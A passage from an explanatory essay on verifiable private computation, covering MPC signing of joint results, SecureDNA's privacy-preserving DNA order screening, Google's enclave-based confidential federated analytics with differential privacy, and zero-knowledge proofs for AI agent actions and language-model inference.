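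Wang and colleagues also publish the commitments and messages on a bulletin board so that outsiders can check the computation and identify anyone who cheated. This record serves as a receipt for the whole run, not just its result.

### Three ways to sign a joint result

Most MPC protocols don't produce a receipt by themselves. The hospitals could draw up a record with the total, a run number, hashes of the program and the policy, and commitments to their inputs. They would then have to decide how to sign it.

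In the simplest approach, each hospital checks the record and signs it with its own key. An auditor verifies the three signatures and can see which hospitals vouched for the result. If hospital C learns the total and then refuses to sign, the auditor can at least see that its signature is missing. All three hospitals would have to cooperate to produce a false record.

With a threshold signature, the hospitals share one signing key, and any large enough group of them can produce a single signature. If two of three are enough, C can't block the receipt, but A and B could sign a false total of 35 without C. The auditor usually can't tell which hospitals signed. The signature therefore proves that enough key holders agreed to sign, not that the number came from the MPC.

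When several parties sign a message jointly, each signer can act as a gate. *HOT Protocol* (2025) describes a design in which every node runs an authorisation check on a message before helping to sign it. A hospital could use this check to confirm that the record contains the total it received.

Threshold signatures also need a way to identify who sent a bad contribution, since just one can spoil the result. FROST, a well-known scheme, lets anyone check each contribution against the signer's own public key, but a large quantum computer could break it. *LaTSEC* (Arzaki, Esgin and colleagues, 2026) offers similar checks in a scheme designed to resist quantum computers. With 60 parties, up to 6 corrupt parties cannot forge a signature, and a random group of at least 46 can sign with at least 99% probability. Checking one contribution takes 1.3 milliseconds.

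This resistance has drawbacks. A LaTSEC signature can take up to 42.6 kibibytes, whereas 60 separate Ed25519 signatures would take less than 4. Fifteen parties could also stop the group from signing, and a trusted dealer has to hand out the key shares.

The third way is to compute the signature inside the MPC. The hospitals hold the signing key in shares, and the program signs the hidden total only if the total passes the policy. The hospitals then open the total and the signature together. This links the receipt more closely to the computation, because no hospital can substitute another number before signing. The hospitals must still ensure that nobody uses the key in any other program. If using the key requires all three hospitals, one honest hospital can ensure this.

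Signing inside the computation usually takes the most computing resources, so some designs do only part of the signing there. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) uses MPC for one of the tests in ML-DSA, a US standard for quantum-resistant signatures, and reveals only whether the test passed. Even so, a dishonest party can learn the result and then abort. In the hospital example, C might have both the total and a valid signature while A and B have neither.

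### Correct answers from false inputs

None of these signatures would reveal a false count. If B enters 70 instead of 7, the hospitals will correctly compute a total of 91, approve it and sign it. A check during the run could reject any count above 50, but B could still enter 40. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' tumour model had the same accuracy with MPC as without it, 88.33%, so the servers computed correctly, but the model still misclassified about one tumour in nine.

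False inputs can also be deliberate. Zheng and colleagues describe car companies that jointly train a model to recognise road signs. One company plants a pattern in its training images so that the finished model mistakes a stop sign bearing that pattern for a speed limit sign. A release policy would probably miss this, because its author wouldn't know which pattern to test.

Cerebro therefore lets the companies investigate later. Before training, each company publishes a signed commitment to its data, and the MPC checks that the data match the commitment. If the model later misbehaves, an outside auditor runs a separate two-party MPC with each company to test the same data for suspicious examples without seeing the data directly. Everyone trusts the auditor not to abort, so if an audit fails to finish, the company is responsible. Zheng and colleagues don't address aborts during the original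 training because they assume that the attacker wants the result of the computation.

For a dataset of 27,000 records, creating and signing the commitment took 24.4 seconds. Checking it inside the MPC took about 4.5 days with a simple method and 2.23 hours with a method that checks many entries at once. That may be reasonable for a model that controls cars, but would be hard to justify for a routine statistic.

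The audit prevents a company from swapping its poisoned data for a clean set, but it finds the poison only if someone writes a suitable test. Hospital B's 40 would match its commitment, so an auditor would have to compare it with evidence from outside the computation, such as patient records.

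## SecureDNA: screening DNA orders without seeing them

An MPC protocol can be much simpler if it only has to handle one kind of query. SecureDNA, a free service that the SecureDNA Foundation launched in late 2022, only checks whether a DNA order matches anything on a list of hazards. It screens orders for companies that synthesise DNA for customers and for benchtop synthesisers, which are machines that print DNA in the user's own laboratory. The check does not reveal the order to the screening service or the hazard list to the company or synthesiser.

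Customers want their orders kept secret because they can reveal unpublished research or trade secrets. The list of sequences to refuse is also hidden, because publishing it might help people learn what to make. According to the MIT Media Lab page for the research group of Kevin Esvelt, one of SecureDNA's developers, many thousands of people have the skills to build a biological weapon, but they would need to know what to make and get a physical copy of it.

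### One order, from windows to verdict

*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) describes the protocol, which runs as follows:

1. **Windows.** The maker's software cuts the order into short, overlapping stretches. The system can screen orders as short as 30 bases, the "letters" of DNA. With windows of that length, an order of 1,000 bases has 971 windows.
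2. **Blinding.** The software hashes each window to a number and disguises the number with a random value that it keeps to itself.
3. **Key servers.** Several independent servers each apply their own share of a secret key to the disguised number.
4. **Unblinding.** The software combines the replies and removes the disguise. It now has a keyed hash of the window, but not the key.
5. **Comparison.** The software sends the keyed hashes to a database that contains the hazards, hashed with the same key, and the database looks for matches.
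6. **Verdict.** The result is to accept the order, raise an alert or deny the order. On a benchtop machine the verdict is final. For a company it is advice, so staff can look into the customer before deciding.

Steps 2 to 4 compute a distributed oblivious pseudorandom function. A pseudorandom function always gives the same output for the same input, but the output looks random and nobody can predict it without the key. It is oblivious if the key holder can help compute the output without learning the input or revealing the key. It is distributed if several servers each hold a share of the key.

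An example with small numbers shows how this is possible. Arithmetic is modulo 23, except in exponents, where it is modulo 11. Let the secret key be 7. To split it among five servers, someone chooses the curve 7 + x + x² and gives each server one of its values at x = 1 to 5, which are 9, 2, 8, 5 and 4 modulo 11. Three points are enough to recover a curve of this kind, but two reveal nothing about the key. Combining the first three servers' shares gives 3 × 9 − 3 × 2 + 8 = 29, which is 7 modulo 11.

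Suppose a window hashes to 3 and the maker picks 4 as its random value. It calculates 3⁴ = 81, which is 12 modulo 23, and sends 12 to the servers. The first three raise 12 to the power of their shares and return 4, 6 and 8. The maker applies the same recipe to the replies, this time by multiplying and dividing:

4³ ÷ 6³ × 8 = 16 (modulo 23)

The maker removes the disguise by cubing 16, which gives 2 modulo 23. Cubing works because 4 × 3 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11. The result is the correct keyed hash, since 3⁷ is also 2 modulo 23. The maker never saw the key, 7, and the servers saw only the disguised value 12, which any other window could have produced with a different random value.

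The maker can send all the windows together, so screening an order takes only one exchange with the key servers and one with the database, unlike the hospitals' comparison. If each disguised number takes 32 bytes, the maker sends each key server about 31 kilobytes for an order of 1,000 bases.

### How many servers would have to collude

The system paper also gives an example where any three of five key servers are enough, so the service keeps running with two offline. Three dishonest servers could rebuild the key, but they couldn't read orders with it alone, because the disguise still hides every window. They would also need the database operator, who receives the hashes after the maker has removed the disguise. Together, the four could hash known sequences and look for them in both the customers' orders and the hazard list.

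The database operator can learn a little on its own. Identical windows produce identical hashes as long as the key stays the same, so the operator can tell when two orders share a stretch of DNA, though not what the stretch is. When an order matches a database entry, the operator also learns which entry it matched.

Splitting the key doesn't remove the need to trust the SecureDNA Foundation. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) points out that the foundation generates the key, controls the root certificates and releases the software. If it kept a copy of the key, the number of servers holding shares would make no difference.

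A wrong answer from a key server is also dangerous. It produces an incorrect hash, which will almost never match anything, and the gate approves an order when it finds no match. The protocol must therefore produce correct results even when some key servers are malicious. A separate cryptographic paper by SecureDNA's designers focuses on this problem.

### False alarms and missed hazards

SecureDNA's developers tested the system on 67 million base pairs of DNA that providers in the United States, Europe and China had synthesised. Almost all real orders are harmless, so they are a good test of how often the gate flags legitimate orders by mistake. They are much better for this than made-up sequences, because real DNA from harmless organisms can resemble that of dangerous relatives.

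Matches by chance should be very rare. There are 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible windows of 30 bases, so even if the list had a billion entries, 67 million random windows would have only about a 6% chance of producing any accidental match. Most false alarms should therefore come from real biological resemblance. The list's curator can reduce these only by judging which sequences are distinctive of a hazard.

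The same test can't measure how many hazards the gate would miss, since real orders contain very few. Measuring that requires a separate test with known hazards and altered versions of them. SecureDNA's database includes the original sequences and some predicted variants, and the operators choose a new set of variants each time they rebuild the database. Testers can't publish a full list of the hazards the gate missed without helping the people it is meant to stop, so outsiders need an independent body to run the test and report an overall result.

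### Exemptions and proof of screening

Some laboratories have good reasons to work with sequences on the list, such as developing vaccines. SecureDNA lets them use exemption tokens, which are signed files that each allow a particular customer to order particular sequences for a limited period. An institution's biosafety officer, who is responsible for handling hazards safely, issues the token, and a chain of certificates links the officer's authority to the foundation. The customer presents the token with the order, and a separate server can check that the person presenting it is entitled to use it. The maker can then fill the order despite the match.

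The token moves the hard decision from the software to the officer, and every signature will still be valid even if the officer grants an exemption carelessly.

The system also produces a signed, timestamped proof of screening, which is a receipt in the sense used for other gates. A customer or regulator can use it to check that screening took place, but a company could screen a harmless sequence, keep the proof and make something else. This substitution is easier to detect with DNA than with most outputs of a computation, because a customer or inspector can sequence the finished molecule and compare it with the screened order, if the proof identifies that order. An inspector would still need some way to find DNA that the company never submitted for screening.

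### What an outside analysis found

Sherman and colleagues reconstructed SecureDNA's protocols partly from its source code, because the written descriptions were not detailed enough. They then used a program that searches for every way a protocol can run. This kind of search can find flaws that experts overlook, such as one in a well-known 1978 authentication protocol that nobody noticed for 17 years.

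Without breaking the cryptography, the researchers found that the key servers and the database could not identify who was querying them. A dishonest server could pose as a maker that had connected to it and get around the limits on how many queries each maker may send. These limits matter because every verdict reveals a little about the list. Version 1.1.0 of the software uses a corrected protocol the researchers proposed.

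They also found that the database's answers were not tied firmly enough to the questions. Only the encrypted connection protected against someone swapping two answers. The software never reconnects in the way a swap would require, so this was a design weakness rather than a working attack. It could still matter for receipts in a future version, because a proof based on a swapped answer would have a valid signature but the wrong verdict.

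SecureDNA's team replied that keeping the list secret was not very important, since public documents already describe most known hazards, and that they also rely on monitoring to detect suspicious behaviour. Sherman and colleagues disagree about the list, and note that much simpler designs would be possible if it didn't need to be secret. I think they are right, because every maker could then download the list and check orders on its own computer without sending them elsewhere. The key servers are worth having only if some of the list needs protection, and the best candidates are newly discovered hazards and the choice of variants. Monitoring may work well, but outsiders can't assess it because its code isn't public.

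### Does any law require the machine to screen?

SecureDNA can screen only the orders that DNA providers submit to it. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known providers have publicly identifiable screening.

No US law in force in 2026 requires a benchtop synthesiser to screen its own jobs. But according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a White House policy of 5 November will require anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. These machines must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

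| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it asks of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| US health department guidance | Voluntary | Makers should identify sequences of concern before synthesis |
| 2024 US framework | Replaced in November | Covered the sale of machines, not each job |
| November 2026 US policy | Phasing in until October 2027 | Must refuse jobs without a screener's authorisation |
| Bills S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Pending in Congress | NTI wants a combined bill to cover all manufacturers, whoever the buyer is |

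The first row comes from *synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a page by ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* builds on existing laws, such as a 2001 act that regulates which sites may hold and work with certain pathogens. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that access to the US market may persuade foreign suppliers to screen even without a treaty.

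The new US policy is a big improvement on asking suppliers to vouch for themselves. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that NIST will set the standards and verify screeners against them, and that suppliers must keep screening records for at least eight years. NIST will also have experts test the screeners by attacking them, which could give the public the independent detection results it lacks. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and be barred from it for up to five years.

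However, the policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, and a future administration could revise it. It applies only to new machines, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but doesn't require them to. Esvelt welcomes the policy but has reservations about its threshold of 50 bases, which is higher than SecureDNA's 30. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly.

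The policy may also be awkward for a screener that doesn't see orders, because verified screeners must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. SecureDNA's database can detect which entry an order matched, but the maker would have to supply the customer's identity and the rest of the sequence. That seems a reasonable compromise, because harmless orders would stay private unless a false alarm exposed them, which is another reason to keep false alarms rare.

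### When the service is unreachable

The spare key servers protect against small failures, but not against a laboratory losing its internet connection or the database going down. In either case, a benchtop machine should fail closed, because otherwise its user could switch off the gate by unplugging the network cable.

Failing closed causes little trouble for a company in a short outage, because it can accept orders and hold them until the service returns. But a laboratory with its own machine probably bought it to avoid waiting, and a hospital might urgently need DNA to make a test during an outbreak. The November policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

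To allow offline work, a machine could store signed approvals for exact sequences it has already screened. A laboratory could then reprint its routine sequences during an outage, but anything new would have to wait. The approvals should expire after a few weeks, because the operators may add a sequence to the hazard list after the machine has screened it. Storing the hazard list itself in every machine would be simplest but less safe, because anyone able to take a machine apart could get the list. An enclave would make this harder, but the machine's owner would have unlimited time alone with the hardware.

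## Google's confidential federated computation: policies enforced by enclaves

SecureDNA's servers can answer only one kind of question about hidden data, whereas Google wanted to run many kinds of program on data from millions of phones. Its older method, federated analytics, keeps raw data on the phone and sends the server a narrower message to combine with messages from other phones. But users couldn't check what the server did with those messages. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system in which each phone attaches a policy to its encrypted data, and only enclave programs listed in that policy can get the key.

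*Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes the first deployment, which was in Gboard, Google's Android keyboard. Gboard needs to learn new words that many people type, without revealing rare, private ones.

### From a phone to a list of new words

Gboard stores words that are missing from its dictionary on the phone. The system then works as follows:

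1. **Query and policy.** The server sends the phone a query that selects what to upload, a policy and a public key. The matching private key is in the ledger, a program that runs in its own enclave.
2. **Checks on the phone.** The phone checks the ledger's attestation. It also checks for proof that the ledger's software and the policy are both in a public transparency log.
3. **Upload.** The phone encrypts the words with a fresh key, then encrypts that key with the ledger's public key. This second encryption is tied to the policy, so decryption fails if anyone swaps in a laxer one.
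4. **Request for keys.** Later, a processing program starts in another enclave and sends its attestation to the ledger. The ledger compares the program's hash and settings with the policy.
5. **Use count.** If the policy allows another use of the upload, the ledger records the use and releases the key. Otherwise it refuses.
6. **First program.** This program limits how many words each phone can contribute and adds up the counts. It encrypts the subtotals for a second program, which needs its own approval from the ledger.
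7. **Noise and release.** The second program combines the subtotals, adds random noise to each count and drops every word whose noisy count is below a threshold. Only the remaining list leaves the enclaves unencrypted.

A phone can't check the attestation of a program that hasn't started yet, so it checks only the ledger's, and the ledger checks every later program. The ledger handles keys rather than the data, so large uploads don't slow it down.

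### Differential privacy

The noise in step 7 provides differential privacy, a limit on how much one phone's data can affect the published result. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one phone's data. For any set of possible results S,

P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the main limit fails. For Gboard's new words, ε is ln 3 per phone per week, so changing one phone's data can make any result at most three times as likely, ignoring δ. If someone thought there was a 1% chance that you had typed a certain word, the results could raise that estimate to about 3% at most.

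Google's earlier method added noise on the phone and had an ε of 10 per day against a server that inspected individual uploads. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, the same 1% suspicion could rise to 99.6%. That guarantee is very weak, but it didn't depend on server hardware. The new guarantee is much stronger while the enclaves work, but if they fail, the individual uploads contain no noise to protect them.

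The noise has to be proportional to the most that one phone can contribute, divided by ε. It also protects against an operator who pads one real record with invented ones to get around a minimum count. After subtracting the invented values, the operator is left with one person's value plus enough noise to hide it.

Even the choice of noise level can leak information. Google's software can automatically limit contributions to the 83rd percentile of what people contribute, which affects the noise level. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a simple version of this feature. Suppose Alice's upload belongs to the group "normal" and possibly also to "embarrassing". The attacker adds 82 fake uploads that belong to one group and 17 that belong to two. Alice's upload is now at the 83rd percentile, so the limit is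 2 if she is in the embarrassing group and 1 if she isn't. Google therefore adds noise to the percentile as well.

### How a query runs out of budget

Each noisy answer reveals a little about the underlying data, and these privacy losses add up. If the noise in a count has a standard deviation of 10, an analyst who runs the query 100 times with fresh noise can average the answers and reduce the standard deviation to 1. A privacy budget caps the total privacy loss.

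Eichner and colleagues give an example policy that lets a program compute a noisy sum if ε is at most 1 and δ is at most 10⁻¹⁵, and lets each step use the data once. They also give an example query with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸. If an analyst ran that query under that policy, the ledger would refuse it:

| Request, in order | Check | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁸ | δ is ten million times too large | Refuse |
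| ε = 1, δ = 10⁻¹⁵ | Both values are within the limits, and no uses so far | Allow and record one use |
| The same query again | No uses left | Refuse |

A program can also keep a running total, much like the payment assistant's daily cap. With a budget of ε = 1, it would allow two queries that use 0.6 and 0.3. A third query using 0.2 would bring the total to 1.1, so the program would refuse it.

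The original ledger counted the uses of every upload separately, which became a bottleneck. A key management service has replaced it, according to Google Parfait's *Confidential Federated Compute*, the page for Google's published code. The new service still holds the keys, but the processing programs now track their own budgets and store the records in the service. A record can be as short as a note that all data from before 1 January 2025 has no budget left, an example given by Cheu and colleagues.

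This change makes the system faster but gives auditors more to read. The key service checks that the right program is running, and that program must calculate the privacy budget correctly. A sample policy in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) contains the full text of a Python program, including a line that caps the privacy loss. A mistake in that program could exceed the budget even if every attestation was valid.

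### Crashes and attempts to restore an old budget

Once Google has spent the budget for a set of uploads, restarting the key service to clear the record would not let it run another query. The keys and the budget records are in the same enclave memory, so a restart destroys both, and nobody can read the uploads again.

That protects privacy, but it would also mean losing the uploads in an ordinary crash. Google therefore runs copies of the service in several enclaves, using a protocol called Raft in which a majority must record each change. With five copies, any two majorities share at least one member. If Google returned one copy to an earlier state, the other four would still have the current record. Losing one or two copies does no harm, but if the whole service goes down, the uploads are lost for good and phones have to send new data.

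An operator could also start two runs at once, before either has spent the budget. The key service lets both compute, because their results are still encrypted. To get a result decrypted, a run must first update the budget record. Once one run has done so, the other is working from an outdated record and can't release its result.

Long training runs must be able to resume after a crash, which creates another opportunity for cheating. Daly and colleagues consider a program that saves encrypted recovery data after every round and publishes a noisy model every tenth round. If it crashes in round 206, a new enclave can resume from the data saved after any of rounds 200 to 205. It rejects anything older, because resuming from round 199 would repeat round 200 and publish a second version of that model with different noise. Comparing the two versions would reveal more than the budget allows. The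 operator stores the recovery files, but the key service records which are still acceptable.

Deletion is harder to guarantee. Keys have expiry dates, but the enclaves have no clock and get the time from the operator. If the operator's clock is badly wrong, phones will not upload. After the upload, however, the operator could slow the clock and keep the data readable for longer than promised, though the limit on uses would still apply.

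### Scale and published results

Van Overveldt and Ramage report that the system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. The earlier method needed weeks and often found nothing in languages with few users.

Google has since used the system on transcripts from the Pixel Recorder app. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how a language model with 4 billion parameters sorts the transcripts into topics inside an enclave. Only users who have turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone" contribute. Analysts can give the model any prompt, even one meant to single out a person, because the published result is still a set of noisy counts. In an example from Tandon's *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, the count for "business meeting" can be released, but the count for "alien encounter" is too small to release.

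Lagzdin and Ramage give ε as 1 per user. But according to Cheu and colleagues, the software treats each upload as a separate unit, so the figure holds for a user only if their phone uploads just once in the period the figure covers. The enclave programs can't ensure this, because the phone controls when it uploads.

The largest published test is Daly and colleagues' work on training Gboard's language models. In the older system, phones did part of the training and had to be available at the right moment. Over 38 days, that system used 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones to train a Japanese model. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

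Because the program has all the data in advance, it can also spread out each phone's contributions. Over 5,000 rounds of training for an English model, it used each phone's data at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. The older system could use a phone's data eight times, with gaps as short as 561 rounds, and would have needed 85% more noise to match the same level of privacy.

In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed as fast with a model from the new system as with the existing one. Training took three weeks instead of two months, and the privacy loss, measured in zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), fell from 0.641 to 0.215. zCDP loss grows roughly with the square of ε. With δ set to 10⁻¹⁰, the usual conversion gives a drop in ε from about 8.3 to 4.7. This improvement is smaller than the "3x smaller privacy budget" that Daly and colleagues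 report might suggest.

The system is still small by the standards of modern AI. The Gboard models have at most 10 million parameters. Tandon says Google's production runs of the Recorder system use only ordinary processors and handle up to about 100,000 inputs per batch. Tandon also says speed and memory are significant obstacles for models above 20 billion parameters. Eichner and colleagues found that enclaves cause a greater slowdown in programs that move a lot of data than in those that mostly calculate, but they give no figures.

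### What outsiders can inspect and what they have to trust

Google publishes the source code of the key service and the processing programs, so anyone can compile it and compare the hashes with those in Rekor, a transparency log run by an independent non-profit. Rekor also contains the policies. Since phones reject any policy that isn't in the log, an auditor can find every program that might process an upload without examining any phones.

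The log records what Google may do with the data, but it does not include a receipt for each computation Google has done. It also does not prevent Google from publishing a weak policy. Google itself signs the policies as acceptable, and phones will upload data under a bad one until somebody notices. Eichner and colleagues suggest also requiring an independent auditor's signature. This would be a simple and valuable improvement, but the production system did not require such a signature as of March 2025.

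A company may run a secret program on each person's data, as long as published code then limits each person's contribution and adds the noise. The privacy guarantee holds whatever the secret program does, provided that it handles one person at a time and retains no data from one person to the next.

Users also have to trust the software on the phone, which makes all the checks before uploading. Google publishes the code for these checks, but it is often part of a larger app that outsiders can't rebuild and compare.

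The biggest assumption is that the enclaves' contents stay secret. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't yet protect against side channels such as the timing of programs or the length of encrypted messages. Eichner and colleagues exclude physical attacks because such attacks require great sophistication, but the cheap forgeries of Intel attestations have since weakened that argument. Google presumably keeps these servers in its own data centres, so the company the system is meant to restrain also holds the hardware. The design gives strong protection against a curious employee or a careless analyst, but much less if Google itself decides to break in.

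A compromised enclave would also expose more than before. Phones used to send only the results of their own training calculations, but they now send the training data itself in encrypted form.

### Picachv: checking each operation

Google's policies approve whole programs, so someone has to read each program to see whether it handles the data properly. *PICACHV* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor, Picachv, that instead checks each operation a query performs. The monitor runs in an enclave beside a database engine.

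Every cell in a table has its own policy, which lists what must happen to the value before anyone can see it. One health research programme requires analysts to combine patients into groups of at least 20. Under a policy like this, a patient's value stays restricted until the query averages it with values from at least 19 other patients. Before releasing a result, the monitor checks that no restrictions remain. When a query joins two tables, the result has to satisfy both tables' policies.

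Chen and colleagues used Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that these rules never release a value that hasn't gone through the required steps. This is much stronger evidence than testing, but it doesn't cover the working monitor, which is a separate program written in Rust. The proof also assumes that the enclave is secure and that the database translates each query correctly.

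A correctly enforced policy can still be too weak. Two permitted totals might cover groups that differ by only one patient, so anyone who sees both can easily work out that patient's value. Picachv can require noise, but the policy's author chooses how much, and Picachv checks one query at a time. It therefore doesn't replace a privacy budget.

Checking every cell is expensive:

| Test | Measured cost |
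|---|---|
| Standard database queries | About 1.2 to 15 times the normal running time |
| Six health data analyses | Checking took 2.7 to 59 times as long as the analysis |
| Loading policies for 1 gigabyte of data | 91.5 seconds |
| Loading policies for 10 gigabytes | 703.6 seconds |

The running times for the standard queries exclude policy loading, and those tests used labels that permitted everything. In the worst health example, the analysis took 24 milliseconds and the check took 1.4 seconds. Few researchers would mind that delay, but a 15-fold slowdown would be a serious problem for a company that runs large queries all day.

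The monitor blocked two of the six health analyses, one because it used patient identifiers and the other because its groups were too small. Picachv works only on tables, so it couldn't have checked a language model that reads transcripts.

### Enclaves compared with MPC

| | Enclaves | MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | Almost any, including language models | Best for simple calculations |
| Speed | Usually close to normal | Often many times slower |
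| Who must be trusted | The chip maker and whoever has the machine | Enough of the parties, depending on the protocol |
| Who can refuse a run | The key service, following the policy | Any party whose participation the protocol needs |

MPC would be a poor way to sort transcripts with a language model, because protecting against cheating parties greatly slowed even Cerebro's simple model. Google's older protocols for adding up data from phones also needed the phones to stay online for several rounds of messages, whereas an enclave system needs only one upload from each phone.

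In return, MPC gives its parties more control. A hospital that holds a necessary share can refuse any new computation, whereas a phone's owner using Google's system agrees once, at upload. When Eichner and colleagues described that system, it had no way to withdraw data after upload. With MPC, there is also no single piece of hardware whose failure exposes everyone's data. For a few hospitals that want to add up patient counts, MPC is probably the better choice.

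Google has started to combine enclaves with encryption that protects individual data even from the server. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) cites the regular discovery of new side channels as a reason not to rely on enclaves alone. In its design, each phone sends one encrypted message, and the server can add the messages together without decrypting them. Small committees of phones hold the information needed to decrypt the noisy total, but not any single message. The server adds the messages inside an enclave, which proves that it is running the published protocol. An attacker who broke into the enclave would still find each phone's data encrypted.

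Google plans to use this system to measure how well Android's on-device safety tools work. This kind of encryption suits that task, which requires only totals. The Recorder system can't use the same protection because its language model has to read each transcript before anything can be added up.

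## Checking an output by proof or by re-running, without trusted hardware

Google's enclaves and EQTY Lab's certificates are only as trustworthy as the chips they rely on and the people who hold those chips. A checker who trusts neither can demand a mathematical proof that the output is correct. The proof can keep the inputs secret, but producing it takes far more computing than the original job. The checker could instead repeat some of the work and compare the results, which takes much less computing than a proof but normally requires access to the data and the model.

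### A payment with a proof attached

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that AI agents attach to each important action a short proof that it satisfies a formal rule. The receiving system rejects the action if the proof fails.

Suppose the payment assistant's rule is that a payment must be within a limit and the payee must be on an approved list. Gabbay turns rules into arithmetic in which zero means true and any positive number means false. An equality becomes a squared difference, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. If the approved payees are numbers 3, 7 and 12, a payment to payee *p* complies when

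R + (p − 3)² × (p − 7)² × (p − 12)² = 0

where R is 0 if the amount is within the limit and 1 if it isn't. With a limit of $1,000, a payment of $200 to payee 7 gives zero. The same payment to payee 8 gives 25 × 1 × 16 = 400, so it breaks the rule.

With the limit and the list kept secret from the bank, a payment could go as follows:

1. The company's finance team sends the bank salted fingerprints of the limit and the approved list.
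2. The agent proposes to pay $200 to payee 7, and the bank replies with a nonce.
3. A proving program loads the real limit and list. It calculates 1,000 − 200 = 800 and finds the hashes that link payee 7 to the list's fingerprint.
4. The program produces a proof that some limit and list match the fingerprints and satisfy the rule for this payment.
5. The bank checks that the certificate has the right policy, payment, fingerprints and nonce. It then checks the proof with a verification key that it approved in advance.

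Proof systems usually calculate modulo a large prime, so a negative difference in step 3, such as the −200 for a payment of $1,200, becomes a very large positive number. The program must therefore also prove that the difference is small, for example that it fits in 20 binary digits.

The bank learns the amount and the payee because it has to make the payment, and it can infer that the limit is at least $200. It doesn't learn the limit itself or who else the company pays. If the bank could see the list, it could check the rule itself with a few lines of code. The proof is therefore useful only when the rule depends on secrets or would take a long time to check directly.

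Like other receipts, the proof can't show that the records are true or that the bank went on to make the payment. If a fraudster is on the approved list, a payment to them will have a valid proof. Gabbay adds that a certificate does not prove that the policy is wise or that the compiler, which turns the rule into arithmetic, is free of bugs.

### Zero-knowledge virtual machines

Few programmers know how to write rules as polynomials. A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) lets programmers write the rules as an ordinary program instead. Gabbay's examples include Cairo, RISC Zero and Jolt.

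For the payment rule, a compiler would translate the program into instructions for a simple simulated processor. The prover runs these on the hidden limit and list, recording the processor's state at every step in a table. It then proves that each row follows from the one before and that every memory read returned the value last written there. The receipt contains the proof and the program's public output, such as "approved" with the payment details and the fingerprints. A verifier checks both against a hash of the program, without running it.

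An operator with a signing key can sign a false "approved", but can't feasibly produce a valid proof that the program gave that output when it didn't. The drawback is that the prover has to account for every instruction the simulated processor runs, including those that only move data. Gabbay's method compiles the rule directly, so it doesn't need a simulated processor.

A zkVM's receipt doesn't necessarily hide the inputs, even though "zk" stands for "zero-knowledge". Dalal, in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, explains that systems such as Succinct's SP1 are designed mainly to produce short proofs that are quick to check. Succinct's VEIL compiler modifies proof systems of this kind so that they also hide the inputs, and increases the prover's work by only about 3%.

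Gabbay leaves measuring how much computation the proofs take to future work, but a hashing measurement from another system gives a rough idea for a small policy check. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that one step of a common hash function adds 2.8 microseconds to the constraint proof, which is one part of making a full proof. At that rate, the twenty or so hashes that link one payee to a list of a million would add about 56 microseconds. The fixed work in making any proof would probably take much longer. Even so, a modern computer should easily handle a rule this simple, though proving a language model's computation is much harder.

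### Proving a language model's answer

Most of the work in a language model is multiplying large matrices, and checking a product can be much easier than computing it. If a provider claims that A × B = C, the checker can pick a random list of numbers *r* and test whether A × (B × r) equals C × r. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, computing C by the standard method takes about 69 billion multiplications of individual numbers, while the test takes about 50 million. A wrong C will almost certainly fail the test if the checker picks *r* after the provider has committed to C.

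Proof systems for language models extend this idea. The provider commits to the weights and all intermediate results, then answers random questions about them. The checker can verify the answers without having the weights. The questions come from a hash of the commitments, so the provider can't choose them and no live exchange is needed.

Progress in proving language-model inference has been fast. A 2025 preprint gave a proving time of 150 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on one processor core, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, proved inference for the much smaller GPT-2 on a CPU, which Solberg reports took about 22 seconds. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proves a language model's inference from end to end. According to noze, the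 startup Attestable announced in August 2026 that it had made such proofs practical, though its benchmarks are early results from one H100 GPU and its system handles only about 16,000 tokens at a time. Some published figures are estimates. *NanoZK* (2026) projects about two minutes for GPT-2 on GPUs, based on CPU tests of smaller components.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion per token. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports tests of a different design on a much smaller model.

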